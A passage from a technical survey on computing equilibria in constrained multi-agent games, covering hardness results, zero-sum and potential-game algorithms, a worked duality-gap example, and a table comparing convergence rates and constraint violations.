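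The idea of the proof fits in a few lines. Without budgets, correlated equilibria are easy to compute because the conditions are linear in the joint distribution $z$. Take two agents with opposite payoffs, $B$ for agent 2 and $-B$ for agent 1, and a constraint that forces agent 1 to play each action as often as agent 2 does. Let $h$ be these common frequencies. If agent 1 ignores the mediator, all it may do is draw from $h$ on its own, while agent 2 may switch to any distribution $y$. At an equilibrium,

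$$-B(z)\ge-h^\top Bh,\qquad B(z)\ge h^\top By .$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $z$ and leaves $h^\top Bh\ge h^\top By$ for every $y$. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, and finding such an $h$ is PPAD-hard for a suitable $B$. Coupled constraints thus remove the computational advantage that correlated equilibria have over Nash equilibria.

The problem remains hard if every budget has a small slack, which lets agent 1 stay strictly under budget by copying $h$, so Slater's condition does not exclude the hard games. An efficient algorithm with the guarantee that Chen and colleagues state would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. For a constant number of players and constant accuracy, a known algorithm takes about $k^{\log k}$ time with $k$ actions. Bernasconi and colleagues show that this is essentially the best possible if PPAD problems take exponential time in general.

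If an agent's cost depends only on its own actions, and a deviating agent must ignore the mediator, then its safe deviations don't depend on what the others do, and the equilibrium conditions are linear again. For a special case of bounded resources, *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* gives a polynomial-time algorithm and a decentralised learning method.

Some of the difficulty arises even without budgets. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which a single agent controls the transitions and the joint policy may depend only on the current state. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker equilibrium, agents must decide whether to deviate before they hear a recommendation. Even a constant-accuracy approximation is hard to compute if the equilibrium has to hold from every starting state. V-learning avoids this obstacle because its joint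 policies may depend on the history. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) also gives up stationarity, solving a sequence of penalised games whose solutions together form a nonstationary Nash solution.

### Zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve without constraints, but private coupled constraints make them hard too. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves hardness even for linear constraints, for which a feasible point is easy to find.

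*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding et al., 2023) gets a positive result by letting each player control its own Markov chain, so that one player's occupancy measures don't depend on the other's policy. Only the reward and the constraint link the two players. Altman and colleagues (2008) had used the same structure to find conditions under which constrained equilibria exist. In Ding and colleagues' setting, the transitions are unknown, the rewards may change arbitrarily, and the costs are random with fixed means. The algorithm seeks a saddle point over the two players' occupancy measures, with a common multiplier for the constraint. Its bounds on regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. The multiplier accumulates signed violations, so the second bound is on net violation.

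### Potential games

A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The simplest case is a team with a common reward. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur et al., 2023) shows that maximising $\Phi$ under common constraints yields a constrained Nash equilibrium.

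Strong duality fails here, however. Suppose two teammates both earn 1 if both play fast, 0.4 if both play slow and nothing if they differ. Both playing fast costs 1, and the budget is 0.25. The dual value is 0.55, as in the one-agent example. If the agents randomise independently, they can earn at most 0.4, by always playing slow. To both play fast a quarter of the time, they would have to mismatch often. For example, if each plays fast with probability 1/2, they earn only 0.35. A shared coin would let them coordinate and close the gap of 0.15.

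As with one agent, a dual method can return an unsafe policy at $\lambda^*=0.6$. Raising the multiplier may not help here. For any $\lambda<1$, "both fast" is still a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, because an agent who switches alone receives a payoff of zero.

Instead of using duality, Alatur and colleagues have the agents take turns, each solving its own CMDP while the others keep their policies fixed. Every turn that improves an agent's return by more than $\varepsilon$ raises $\Phi$ by the same amount, so the number of such turns is at most the range of $\Phi$ divided by $\varepsilon$. If the agents start from a feasible profile and solve each CMDP exactly, they stay within the common budget throughout. However, they have to agree on whose turn it is, and they may stop at a poor equilibrium. In the example, if both play fast half the time, neither can gain by changing its policy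 alone within the budget, although both would earn more by always playing slow.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) gives a method in which all agents update at once, each seeing only the state and its own actions and rewards. The method solves a series of easier problems, each of which penalises moving far from the current policies. With exact gradients and a uniform Slater condition, it reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps. The guarantee covers the best policy profile found along the way, and earlier profiles may violate the constraints.

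The method in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) keeps every iterate feasible, but only in games without states. Each player adds $\eta\log(\text{slack})$ to its utility for each common constraint and follows its own gradient. Since this term is the same for everyone, the game still has a potential, and the players' separate updates amount to gradient ascent on it. Step sizes shrink with the slack, so no update crosses the boundary. The players observe the value and gradient of the common constraints but not each other's strategies. The method takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ without constraints.

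It has to start strictly inside the feasible region, and finding a feasible point is NP-hard even for two players whose constraints are linear in each strategy separately. The proof also assumes that utilities and constraints are concave in each player's own strategy. Values in a Markov game are not concave in this way, as the two-gate example in section two shows, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave that case open.

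| Result | Game | What agents share | Rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | General | State, random numbers | $H^9SA^2/\varepsilon^4$ samples | Net (stated as positive) |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | Zero-sum, separate chains | Multiplier | $\sqrt K$ regret | $\sqrt K$, net |
| Alatur and colleagues | Markov potential | State, order of turns | Order $1/\varepsilon$ turns | 0 with exact solutions |
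| Jordan, Barakat and He | Markov potential | State | $1/\varepsilon^4$ gradient steps | Possible before the final profile |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Potential, no states | Constraint values and gradients | $1/\varepsilon^3$ gradient steps | 0 at every step |
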